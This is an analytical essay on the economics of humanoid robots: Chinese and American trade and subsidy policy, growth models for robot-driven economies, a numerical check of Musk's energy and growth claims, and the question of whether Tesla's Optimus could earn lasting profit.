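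Investors have since become more cautious. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that monthly investment in the industry fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October. Unitree sold shares at 150.80 yuan each when it listed in Shanghai in August. They reached 1,100 yuan on the first day, fell to 405 in October and recovered to about 746 by 1 December. Another maker, Leju, suspended its plans to list. The research firm GGII expects at least 15 per cent of Chinese makers to fail or find a buyer within three years.

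A crash would hurt investors more than it would hurt China's position. China also had too many makers of solar panels and electric cars, and the survivors ended up making very good products at very low prices. Musk described Chinese solar cells as "farcically cheap". If weak robot companies close, stronger ones can hire their engineers and buy their machines. The greater danger for China is that demand collapses before the robots become useful, forcing the suppliers of gears and motors to close as well.

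### What China's government does

China's industry ministry published a plan in October 2023 that called for mass production of humanoids by 2025 and a reliable supply chain by 2027. China met the first target if a few thousand robots a year count as mass production. Fortune reported that humanoids are among the technologies the government wants to advance in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030.

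China's local governments offer humanoid makers grants and cheap space, state funds buy shares in start-ups, and public bodies buy robots. In May 2025 Reuters found that state purchases of humanoids and related technology rose from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024. These purchases give makers orders before private customers have much use for the robots, which is one way around the deadlock between robot makers and their suppliers. They also make it harder to tell how much demand there would be without the state.

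*China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes China's dominance to cheap hardware, a deep supply chain and state backing. Subsidies alone would probably not have been enough. A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026) credits competitiveness rather than subsidies, but the purchases Reuters counted show that the state has helped.

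China has also begun to restrict robot exports. From 29 December 2026, its companies will need licences to export some legged robots, such as those that weigh at least 80 kilograms with a battery or can run at 20 kilometres an hour. The rule for finished machines excludes two-legged robots, so Unitree can still export its humanoids. But the rules for software and know-how cover every kind of legged robot, as Stan (2026) explains in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*.

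The controlled know-how covers robot arms, dexterous hands, flexible joints and sensors, according to EconoTimes' *China Will Require Export Licenses for Certain Legged Robots Dec. 29* (2026). An American company could still buy a Chinese humanoid, but might need Beijing's permission to have a Chinese partner design a hand for it. The commerce ministry says that the controlled items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it will approve applications that meet the requirements (Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*, 2026). The effect on American companies will depend heavily on how quickly it does so, and its licensing of magnet exports has already delayed Optimus.

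### What America's government does

The United States has relied more on keeping foreign robots out. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they can be sold in the country, stopped approving new models of foreign-produced mobile robots. Models it had already approved can stay on sale (FCC, 2026), so Americans can still buy an approved Unitree robot but probably not its successor. The agency cited the risks of spying, remote hijacking and dependence on foreign suppliers. *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (CBS News, 2026) describes China as the target, although the rule applies to every foreign country.

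It can also apply to American companies. A robot counts as American only if its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its parts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. The threshold rises to 75 per cent in 2029. For a robot with $30,000 of parts, that allows about $10,500 of foreign parts now and $7,500 from 2029. Tesla could import all 14 harmonic reducers, which would cost about $3,300 at 2024 prices, and still meet the threshold, but it could not import all the actuators, which make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

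A company can avoid the parts test in two ways. The test does not apply to off-the-shelf commercial products, though a new robot may not qualify, because that category normally means goods already on sale in quantity. A company can also ask the Department of War for a conditional approval, which requires it to list every component and commit money to a plan for moving production to America. Morrison Foerster considers approval very unlikely for a robot that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers.

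The Commerce Department opened a separate inquiry into robots, industrial machinery and their parts on 2 September 2025. It is using Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security (PolicyRisk's *Robots Invading?*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told executives in June 2026 that "we don't want state-subsidized robotics attacking us in America", according to notes that Politico obtained and Global Times quoted.

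President Trump announced the result on 28 October in the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). He accepted that the imports threatened national security but set no new tariff. Officials have 180 days, until late April 2027, to negotiate with other countries and report on progress, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026). Tariffs could follow if the talks fail.

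American robot companies want more than protection. In March 2025 Tesla, Boston Dynamics and others asked Congress for a national robotics strategy and a federal office to run it. In early 2026 House members introduced a bill to set up a national commission on robotics. In March 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer proposed the American Security Robotics Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese humanoids and other ground robots. That would close a gap in the FCC's rule, which does not cover federal purchases. None of these measures would give American robot makers the early orders that Chinese makers get from the state.

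### When a tariff helps an American maker

A tariff on finished robots helps an American robot maker, while a tariff on parts raises its costs. Suppose a foreign robot sells in America for $50,000 without a tariff. An American company builds a similar robot with $30,000 of imported parts and sells it for the same price, which leaves $20,000 for wages, factories and profit. In the table, foreign sellers are assumed to pass the whole tariff on to their customers.

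| Tariff | Price the American maker can charge | Cost of its parts | Left for wages, factories and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| 25% on robots only | $62,500 | $30,000 | $32,500 |
| 25% on robots and parts | $62,500 | $37,500 | $25,000 |
| 25% on parts only | $50,000 | $37,500 | $12,500 |

Economists call the percentage change in the last column the effective rate of protection. If t is the tariff on robots, p the tariff on parts and a the share of the original price that goes on parts,

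effective protection = (t − ap)/(1 − a)

If parts make up 60 per cent of a robot's pre-tariff price (a = 0.6), a 25 per cent tariff on imported robots alone gives American robot makers an effective protection rate of 62.5 per cent. The same tariff on imported parts alone gives them a rate of minus 37.5 per cent, so it acts as a tax on making robots in America.

The FCC already keeps new foreign humanoids out, so a tariff on finished robots would add little. A tariff on parts would do Tesla and Figure more harm than good as long as they import many of them. It could help American gear makers find customers, and the United States needs that industry. Bob Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the components maker Novanta, worries most about America's shortage of sensors, actuators and precision gears, according to SunMedia's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). But a new gear factory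 takes years to build, and robot makers would pay the tariff in the meantime. A subsidy for American gears would help gear makers without raising robot makers' costs.

Tariffs on metal and machinery already make American factories more expensive. In April 2026 Trump set duties of 50 per cent on products made of steel, aluminium or copper, 25 per cent on goods that consist mostly of these metals, and a temporary 15 per cent on fixed industrial machinery, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. The $2.3 billion of grinders in the earlier estimate for roller screws would cost $345 million more if Tesla imported them all at the 15 per cent rate. Spread over five years, that is $69 a robot at a million robots a year but $3,450 at 20,000 a year, so the tariff adds the most per robot for a company that is just starting.

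Musk complained to Patel and Collison about another tariff, on imported solar panels, which he put at several hundred per cent. He thinks electricity is one of America's main weaknesses, and the tariff raises the price of solar panels, one of the quickest ways to get more of it. He does accept tariffs as an answer to foreign subsidies.

Protection at home does not help an American company sell abroad. China exported 11.3 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion) of robots of all kinds to 148 countries in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). A buyer in Brazil or Indonesia can choose a Unitree H2 for $29,900 regardless of American rules. If those rules push Tesla towards parts that cost nearly three times as much, as in the estimate of $131,000 against $46,000, Optimus would have to do far better work than Chinese robots to compete in those markets.

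## How much could such robots expand the economy?

Musk has described AI and Optimus as bringing double-digit economic growth within a few years. He has also described them as leading to an economy about 100,000 times the size of today's, which he associates with harnessing a millionth of the Sun's energy.

Musk wrote on X on 24 December 2025 that double-digit growth was coming "within 12 to 18 months", according to ForkLog, which means between late December 2026 and late June 2027. He added that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, if "applied intelligence" is a proxy for economic growth. *World's Richest Person Elon Musk Sees Double-Digit US Growth Within 18 Months* (Sri, 2025) reported that the American economy had just had its fastest quarter in two years. Tesla expects to deliver its first robots to customers around the end of 2027, which is too late for Optimus to be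 the reason if the double-digit forecast comes true.

Some people at AI companies expect similar growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people in a post to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Musk endorsed it. The world economy has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year.

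| Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 390 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 121 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 44 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 17 years |

No country that was already rich and fully employed has kept up growth of 10 per cent a year for long. China averaged about 10 per cent for three decades, but it could adopt machines that richer countries had already developed. The American economy grew by 17 to 19 per cent a year from 1941 to 1943, when it had millions of unemployed people to put to work.

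### A millionth of the Sun

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the world's power stations generate about 3.5 × 10¹² watts on average. A millionth of the Sun's output, compared with today's electricity, is therefore

(3.8 × 10²⁶ × 10⁻⁶)/(3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸

That is about 100 million times today's electricity. Musk's figure of 100,000 is too low by a factor of 1,000, and he allowed for an error of only a factor of ten. Compared with all the energy people use, including petrol and gas for heating, the multiple is about 20 million, which is still about 200 times his figure.

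Musk gave a different number on the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, where he equated a millionth of the Sun's output with a million times today's electricity. He said that humanity uses about a trillionth of the Sun's energy. The world's electricity is about a hundred-trillionth of it, so his multiple is too low by a factor of about 100.

The mistake means his economy would need much less of the Sun's output than he thought. Generating 100,000 times today's electricity would take about a billionth of it. The Earth receives only about half a billionth, as Musk told Patel, so people would have to collect most of the energy in space.

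Musk does plan to expand into space. He told Patel that rockets from Earth could launch about a terawatt (10¹² watts) of solar-powered satellites a year, and that a mass driver (an electric catapult) on the Moon could probably launch a petawatt (10¹⁵ watts) a year. At a petawatt a year, reaching 100,000 times today's electricity would take 350 years, and reaching a millionth of the Sun's output would take 380,000 years. For anyone now alive to see Musk's figures reached, the lunar factories and catapults would have to keep multiplying.

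Energy is also different from economic output, which is the market value of the goods and services that people produce. America generated about as much electricity in 2023 as in 2005, yet its economy grew by about 40 per cent. China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as America but has a smaller economy at market exchange rates. Musk's proxy works better for heavy industry, where output depends closely on power. It works badly for a 100,000-fold increase, because things lose value as they become plentiful. A household that already has enough electricity would pay very little for a second supply, let alone 100,000 more.

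### What changes when companies can build labour

Economists often describe an economy with the equation

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income, about 0.3. If a country doubles its capital but not its labour, its output rises by only 23 per cent, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the last and raises output by the same 23 per cent. Wear, meanwhile, grows in step with the capital, until replacing old machines takes all the investment. Economists call this diminishing returns. Rich countries have kept growing mainly because better technology makes each worker more productive, by about 2 per cent a year.

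A robot that can do a person's work changes this, because a company can build more labour. If a country doubles both its capital and its labour, its output doubles, and it can do the same again. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, give the simplest version:

Y = AK + BL

Here machines and people can replace each other completely, B is the productivity of human labour, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the owners reinvest a share s of what the machines produce and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate sA − d. If each machine can build one more a year, the owners reinvest 30 per cent of output and 10 per cent of the machines wear out, the stock grows at a rate of 0.2 and doubles every three and a half years. If the owners reinvest 60 per cent,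 it doubles in about 17 months. Faster growth therefore means lower consumption at first.

As in the earlier model of robots building robots, growth would accelerate if the machines kept improving. Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to make more machines would speed up growth dramatically even if technology did not improve. Machines that only did research might not, because new ideas become harder to find. This supports Musk's point about robots building robots more than his point about three exponential trends.

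Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated how cheap an artificial worker must be for growth to exceed 30 per cent a year, their threshold for explosive growth. They found that the cost of replacing one worker must be no more than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of its output that the economy saves and invests. At a saving rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000.

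Erdil and Besiroglu had software in mind, but the formula can also be applied to robots. Suppose an Optimus costs $25,000, the middle of Musk's range, and does 3,000 hours of human-equivalent work a year. That equals the work of 1.67 employees at 1,800 hours each, so replacing one employee costs $15,000. If Optimus could do every job, it would barely pass the test.

However, the formula assumes that the machines wear out slowly. If robots last three years, a third of the stock wears out annually. With that rate for robots and 5 per cent for other capital, the same equations give growth of about 9 per cent a year instead of 30. Growth of 30 per cent would then require the economy to save about 35 per cent of its output. America saves less than 20 per cent and China more than 40. The durability of the robot's hands, which Tesla is struggling to improve, therefore matters almost as much to economic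 growth as the robot's price.

Erdil and Besiroglu also expect growth to accelerate, since a larger economy can pay for more research. They rely on an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. This gain adds to the output that the extra machines and workers produce. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against confidence in that number because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

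### A model without robots

*GATE* (2025), a more detailed simulation by the research group Epoch AI, describes a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In the simulation, the world economy grows during automation at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of 3 per cent a year.

In the standard simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), economic growth exceeds 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, and exceeds 30 per cent when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 per cent. Potlogea and Ho also ran a more pessimistic version, in which investors are unsure how much AI can automate, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who lose their tasks cannot move to others. Growth is still 12 per cent a year in that version when AI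 can do 40 per cent of tasks.

The model is already far off on investment in AI. Its figure for 2025 alone is $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres over several years. Potlogea and Ho do not know the main reason for the gap. They also think the model's standard forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely to come true.

For Optimus, a more important problem is that GATE contains no robots. It assumes that software can replace any worker once there is enough computing power. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model does not separate manual tasks from mental ones, and that data for physical tasks can be especially costly to gather. To replace a warehouse worker, a real employer would need to buy a robot with durable hands as well as computing power. GATE's results are good evidence that partial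 automation could matter a great deal, but they cannot show how soon robots will provide it.

### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that very intelligent AI would transform the world quickly only if it also had factories that build more and better factories. They expect this to happen in three stages.

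| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, with AI telling them what to do | Ten times the physical output within a few years |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Doubling about once a year |
| Nanotechnology | Machines on the scale of molecules | Doubling in days or weeks |

In the first stage, AI does all the planning and engineering and instructs workers step by step, for example through a headset. An inexperienced worker could then do nearly as well as an expert. The estimate depends partly on how much better the best workers are than average ones. In a comment quoted under the LessWrong version, David Manheim objected that the best may be many times better, in which case Davidson and Hadshar are too cautious.

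I think this stage is more likely to disappoint. Tenfold growth in five years would be 58 per cent a year, about three times America's growth at the height of its war mobilisation. Output of some single products grew faster than that. Epoch AI found that American production of fighter planes grew as much as 2.8-fold a year during the war, and synthetic rubber 4.65-fold. But those industries could take workers and steel from others, which a whole economy cannot do. A perfectly instructed worker also cannot make a furnace heat steel faster. Still, even doubling output in this stage would matter, because it would require no humanoids.

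The second stage, in which robots take over the physical work, is the one that resembles Musk's idea. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the whole system of robots, factories and suppliers could copy itself about once a year using today's physical technology, if AI does all the mental work. Binder calculated a similar figure from American industrial data.

A rough check supports both. Erdil and Besiroglu put America's capital stock at $70 trillion, and the country produces about $30 trillion a year. More than half of the capital is housing, roads and other public works, which robots would not need to copy. The rest is worth about one year's output. The check is optimistic, because most of today's output is services such as health care and teaching, which cannot be turned into machine tools. The economy would first have to make many more machines and far less of everything else.

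The doubling time could then shorten as manufacturers gain experience. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would take less than five years in total, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on adds up to 5. On paper, the number of robots becomes infinite by the end of the fifth year, so some physical limit would have to stop the process before then.

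The third stage depends on technology that nobody has. Davidson and Hadshar base it on experience curves like Wright's law, and on living things, some of which copy themselves within days. One LessWrong reader questioned whether evolution had found the fastest possible design, since engineers might do better. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses weekly doubling. At that pace, output would grow 100,000-fold in 17 weeks, so natural resources would become the limit almost at once.

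A commenter on the Alignment Forum version mentioned a historical comparison, which he attributed to Epoch AI, for how far growth could run before it met such a limit. Between the start of farming and the point where population growth stopped driving the acceleration, the economy grew by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold. The commenter considered this a weak guide and thought Epoch AI expected more. Thirtyfold growth would be an enormous change, but it is only about five doublings, and Musk's 100,000-fold growth requires almost 17.

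### Land, copper and energy

Collison's objection was that growth would run short of land or copper. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources now account for less than 5 per cent of income and that this share is not appreciably rising. If resources keep a constant share, long-run growth is

growth of output = growth of technology/(1 − m)

where m is the share of income that goes to things people can build more of. Capital alone earns about 33 per cent today. If robots replaced labour, the share would rise to 95 per cent, with resources earning the other 5. Technology that improved by 1 per cent a year would then produce growth of 20 per cent instead of 1.5.

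This reply depends heavily on the 5 per cent share of resources. If scarcity drove that share up to 20 per cent, growth would be 5 per cent. If nothing could replace a scarce resource, its share would keep rising and growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek accept this but do not expect such a hard limit soon.

Fast growth could quickly exhaust known copper reserves. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year, and reserves are a little under a billion tonnes. They would last about 28 years if mining grew by 3 per cent a year, but only ten if it grew by 30 per cent. Adding all the copper that geologists think remains to be found would extend that to only about 16 years. A billion robots with 5 kilograms of copper each would use less than three months' production, but the power lines, motors and buildings for a vastly larger economy would need far more. Aluminium, one of the most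 common elements in the Earth's crust, can replace copper in many cables, and manufacturers can recycle both. But refining aluminium takes a lot of electricity, so the shortage would largely shift from copper to energy.

There is enough energy for the economy to grow a good deal. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses, according to Trammell and Korinek. Patel estimated that generating an average of one terawatt of solar power would take 1 per cent of the land in the United States, which now uses about half a terawatt of electricity. Panels on a tenth of the country's land could therefore supply about 20 times the electricity it uses now. A billion robots drawing an average of 500 watts each would use half a terawatt, about as much as the whole country does now.

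Collison's objection is therefore weak against double-digit growth, which could continue for decades before the Earth ran short of energy, but very strong against 100,000-fold growth. Musk's answer was to use the Sun's energy, and he would need the mass driver to reach that scale.

### Work that stays slow or human

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. As other industries become more productive, such work becomes relatively expensive and takes up a larger share of spending. The opposite happened to farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. Farms became so productive that further improvement hardly affects the whole economy.

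Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of automation. Output requires many different tasks, and plenty of one can only partly make up for a shortage of another. Trammell and Korinek write the model as

Y = (∫ Yᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i and ρ is a negative number. The further ρ is below zero, the more a slow task holds back the rest. GATE uses −0.65. The table shows the most that output could rise if robots did a share of all tasks in unlimited quantities and people moved to the others.

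| Share of tasks done by robots | Limit if ρ = −0.65 | Limit if tasks cannot replace each other at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 119,000 times | 100 times |

The last column applies to the whole economy the same formula that was used to calculate the limit on Musk's robot factory, Amdahl's law. Even on GATE's milder assumption, robots would have to do about 99 per cent of tasks to reach Musk's factor of 100,000.

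Automating half of all tasks could still produce a large one-off rise in output. If robots took over that half in ten years, output could grow by 7 per cent a year in the stricter case and 19 per cent in the milder one. Growth would then slow unless automation continued. Erdil and Besiroglu count such a burst as a separate route to explosive growth because it needs no permanent change in how the economy works.

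The same model can explain why two centuries of automation have not produced explosive growth. When capital is plentiful and firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a constant rate. With ρ at −0.65, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 2.5 per cent, roughly the usual rate in rich countries. Growth of 10 per cent would require automating about 4 per cent of them each year. Musk therefore needs robots and AI to take over tasks about four times as fast as earlier machines did, and to keep up that pace as the remaining tasks become harder.

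People may keep doing some tasks because customers prefer a human. Trammell and Korinek mention child care, sport, religious services and human oversight of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such preferences would hold back growth much if machines could do everything else. I agree for the first few doublings of output, since these services are a small part of today's economy. Like the quartet, they would become a larger part as robots made everything else cheap.

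### Plants and permits

Factories, mines and power lines take time to build. Epoch AI estimates that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take six to ten months.

A delay slows growth without stopping it. Suppose the stock of machines would grow at a rate r if new ones started work immediately, but each takes τ years to come into use. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

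g = r e^(−gτ)

The table starts from an economy that would double every year without delays.

| Delay before new capacity works | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 100% |
| 7.5 months | 1.4 years | 66% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 41% |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 25% |
| 10 years | 4.6 years | 16% |

Erdil and Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which delays of a few years reduced growth only slightly. Even a country that took a decade to build everything could have double-digit growth if its robots did all the work.

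Permit refusals are more serious than delays, because a company that cannot get approval elsewhere cannot build its plant at all. Musk told Patel that xAI had permit trouble in Tennessee while it was building its Colossus 2 data centre, so it put the power plant a few miles away in Mississippi. He also said that utilities spend a year studying a new connection, and that gas turbines are sold out through 2030 because only three companies cast their blades and vanes. Robots might help make turbine blades, but companies would still need permits.

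Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously for this reason. They think it could prevent explosive growth, but only if countries coordinated for a long time, because any country that allowed the robots would gain so much. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage. Competition between countries makes it unlikely that all of them would refuse the robots permanently. A few countries could still delay their own growth by decades, which matters for Musk's forecast because it was about America.

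### Would anybody buy so much?

Fast growth requires people to want the output. The world produces about $14,000 per person each year, and America about $90,000. World output per person would have to grow more than sixfold to match America's current level, which would take almost 20 years at 10 per cent a year. A lack of wants is therefore a poor objection to double-digit growth, though many people might not have the money to buy what they want if robots took their jobs.

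A 100,000-fold increase would give each person about $1.4 billion a year. Nobody could spend that on food, housing and holidays, so most of the output would have to go into more machines, computing or projects such as settling other planets. Trammell and Korinek show that owners would keep investing as long as the return was high and they still wanted somewhat more in the future. Growth would slow only if that desire faded quickly enough as people became richer. Economists have no evidence about what people would want if everyone had that much income.

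### Why some economists expect little

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects AI to raise America's output by less than 2 per cent in total over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho. He multiplies the share of work that AI will do by the saving on that work. In 2024 he estimated that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for about 4.6 per cent of tasks within a decade and would save about 14 per cent of the cost of those tasks, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent.

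The same method works for Optimus. Manufacturing is about 10 per cent of the American economy, and wages are roughly half of that. If robots did 15 per cent of factory work (the middle of Musk's guess for version 3 at a Gigafactory) and halved the cost of that work, the country would save about 0.4 per cent of its output. This would be a one-time gain, and growth would then return to normal.

Acemoglu and the modellers at Epoch AI disagree mainly about how much work machines will do. The task model above also gives a small gain if machines do 5 per cent of tasks, and Acemoglu's formula gives a large one at 50 per cent, although it is accurate only for small changes. He based his estimate on how software seemed likely, in 2024, to develop. AI's abilities have grown very quickly since then, but mostly in mental work. For physical work, his low share of tasks still looks closer to the present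 state of robots than Epoch AI's high share.

The number of robots also limits their effect in this decade. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many humanoids the world could make if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. It judged that production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If 10 million were at work by then, each doing 3,000 human-equivalent hours a year, they would add about 0.4 per cent to the hours that people work worldwide.

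If all 10 million robots were in the United States, they would add about 10 per cent to the country's working hours. With enough machines and buildings for them to use, output might also rise by about 10 per cent over several years. For robots alone to raise American output by 10 per cent in a single year, companies would have to put about 10 million of them to work that year, ten times what Tesla designed the Fremont line to make annually. Sustaining that growth rate would take more robots each year.

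## Who would receive the money?

A new machine can make a country much richer without making much money for the company that builds it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American innovators kept about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

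Solar panels are a more recent example. The world installed a record number of them in 2024, yet Longi, one of the largest makers, lost about 8.6 billion yuan that year because so many Chinese companies could make nearly the same panel. Tesla could lose money in the same way if rival robots can build copies of themselves as cheaply as Optimus can.

### Profit per robot

Suppose Tesla builds an Optimus for $25,000, the middle of Musk's range, and the robot does 3,000 human-equivalent hours of work a year for three years. At $30 an hour, that work is worth $270,000. If electricity, repairs and supervision cost $10,000 a year, the robot is worth $240,000 to its buyer.

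With no competition, Tesla could charge up to that amount, and the table assumes it would charge half that amount. Once another company can make an equally good robot, Tesla can charge only about what that company needs to cover its costs, including a normal return on its factories.

| | No rival | Rivals need $40,000 | Rivals need $27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an Optimus | $120,000 | $40,000 | $27,000 |
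| Tesla's profit per robot | $95,000 | $15,000 | $2,000 |
| Buyer's gain per robot | $120,000 | $200,000 | $213,000 |
| Tesla's profit on a million robots | $95 billion | $15 billion | $2 billion |

The robot creates $215,000 of value in every column, and competition determines who gets it. The buyers may not keep their share for long. If every warehouse company has cheap robots, they will undercut one another, and the gain will pass to shoppers.

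If robots that build robots halved everyone's costs in the last column, Tesla's cost would fall to $12,500 and its rivals' to $13,500. Tesla's profit would fall from $2,000 to $1,000 per robot, so it would have to sell twice as many robots to earn the same amount. Falling costs raise Tesla's profit per robot only if its costs fall by more than its rivals' costs.

### What could keep the money at Tesla

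If Tesla had the only useful humanoid for two years and sold a million a year at $120,000 each, it would earn $190 billion, several times what it has spent on factories. But Chinese companies already sell thousands of humanoids a month, so Tesla's lead would have to come from making more capable robots.

Data could make such a lead last. Every Optimus at work could record its mistakes, and Tesla could use the recordings to improve the rest. Better robots would attract more customers, who would supply more data. This is probably Tesla's best hope of lasting profits, though rivals with robots in factories can collect data too, and each extra hour of data usually improves a network less than the last. Musk also acknowledged competition in software. When Patel asked about xAI's plan for a digital worker, he replied, "Everyone's gonna do it by the way, not just us," according to Patel.

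Having its own gear factories would help Tesla as long as gears are scarce worldwide, because rivals that could not buy enough harmonic reducers could not take its customers by cutting prices. But high profits would encourage other companies to build gear factories, and robots good enough to justify Musk's claim would help them do so faster.

American import rules protect Tesla from new Chinese models at home, but not from Figure, Agility or 1X, or from Chinese robots in other countries. Patents last 20 years but seem to offer even less protection, because they cover particular designs and engineers can make a robot's joint in several ways. In 2014 Musk also promised that Tesla would not sue companies that used its patents in good faith, though that promise concerned electric cars.

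A company that sells robots capable of building robots could turn every customer into a competitor. Tesla could forbid customers to use Optimus for making robots, and enforce this through the robot's software. It could also charge for that software every month, as it does for its driving system. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (Su, 2026) reports that the driving system had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026. Both methods work only if customers cannot get an equally good robot without these terms.

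Tesla might instead keep the robots and sell what they make. At first it wouldn't have to share any of the robots' value, but it would compete with other makers of cars, batteries or whatever else the robots produced.

### Owners of what stays scarce

Collison mentioned land and copper as limits on growth. The owners of land and copper deposits could also end up with much of the money. Suppose copper sells for $10,000 a tonne and costs $6,000 to mine, half of which is wages, and robots cut the wage bill by 90 per cent. The cost falls by $2,700 per tonne. If there are plenty of similar deposits, mining companies will open them and compete until the price has fallen by a similar amount. If all the good deposits are already in use, the price stays at $10,000 and the mine's owner gains the $2,700.

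The same goes for a building site with a grid connection, a permit to build a power station, or a factory that makes advanced chips. If robot makers wanted two million chips and the factory could make only one million, its owner could raise the price until they wanted only one million. That would move profit from robot makers to chipmakers, which gives Tesla a good reason to plan its own chip factory.

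Owners of natural resources, who now receive less than 5 per cent of all income, would do well in a robot economy only if growth made resources scarcer faster than engineers found substitutes. Land in popular cities is the resource most likely to stay scarce, since robots cannot create more of it within walking distance of the centre.

### What Tesla spends and earns now

Optimus currently costs Tesla money, and Tesla reports no revenue from it. The table compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, using figures from Su and from Tesla (2026).

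| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $28.10 billion | $28.05 billion |
| Research and development | $1.63 billion | $2.76 billion |
| Operating income | $1.62 billion | $0.72 billion |
| Net income | $1.37 billion | $0.79 billion |
| Capital spending | $2.25 billion | $4.73 billion |

Operating income, the profit before interest and tax, fell by 56 per cent. Li (2026), in *特斯拉 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 7.87 亿美元，同比下降 43%*, reports that Tesla attributed this partly to spending on AI and other research. Research spending rose by about $1.1 billion, more than the fall in operating income of about $0.9 billion. Tesla does not publish how much of its research spending went on Optimus, and the total also covers self-driving software, chips and new cars.

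Cars brought in $20.56 billion of Tesla's third-quarter revenue, services and other sales $4.61 billion, and energy $2.88 billion, according to Cailian Press's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026). These three categories add up to the total, so Optimus has no separate line.

In October, Tesla cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion. It had spent $13 billion by the end of September, according to *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026). Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, credited the saving to efficient management. Haris Khurshid, chief investment officer of Karobaar Capital, told reporters he wanted to know whether Tesla had merely moved the spending to later quarters or the robots and robotaxis were progressing much more slowly than expected. Both are possible, since Tesla also owed $3.67 billion for equipment and construction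 it had already booked.

Tesla has enough cash to wait years for Optimus to become profitable. It had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Its operations brought in $1.53 billion more that quarter than it spent on equipment and buildings, but changes in working capital, such as reducing inventory and paying suppliers later, contributed $2.59 billion. Without those changes, Tesla would have been about $1.1 billion short. At that rate its cash would last about ten years, and a shortfall five times as large would still leave it two years.

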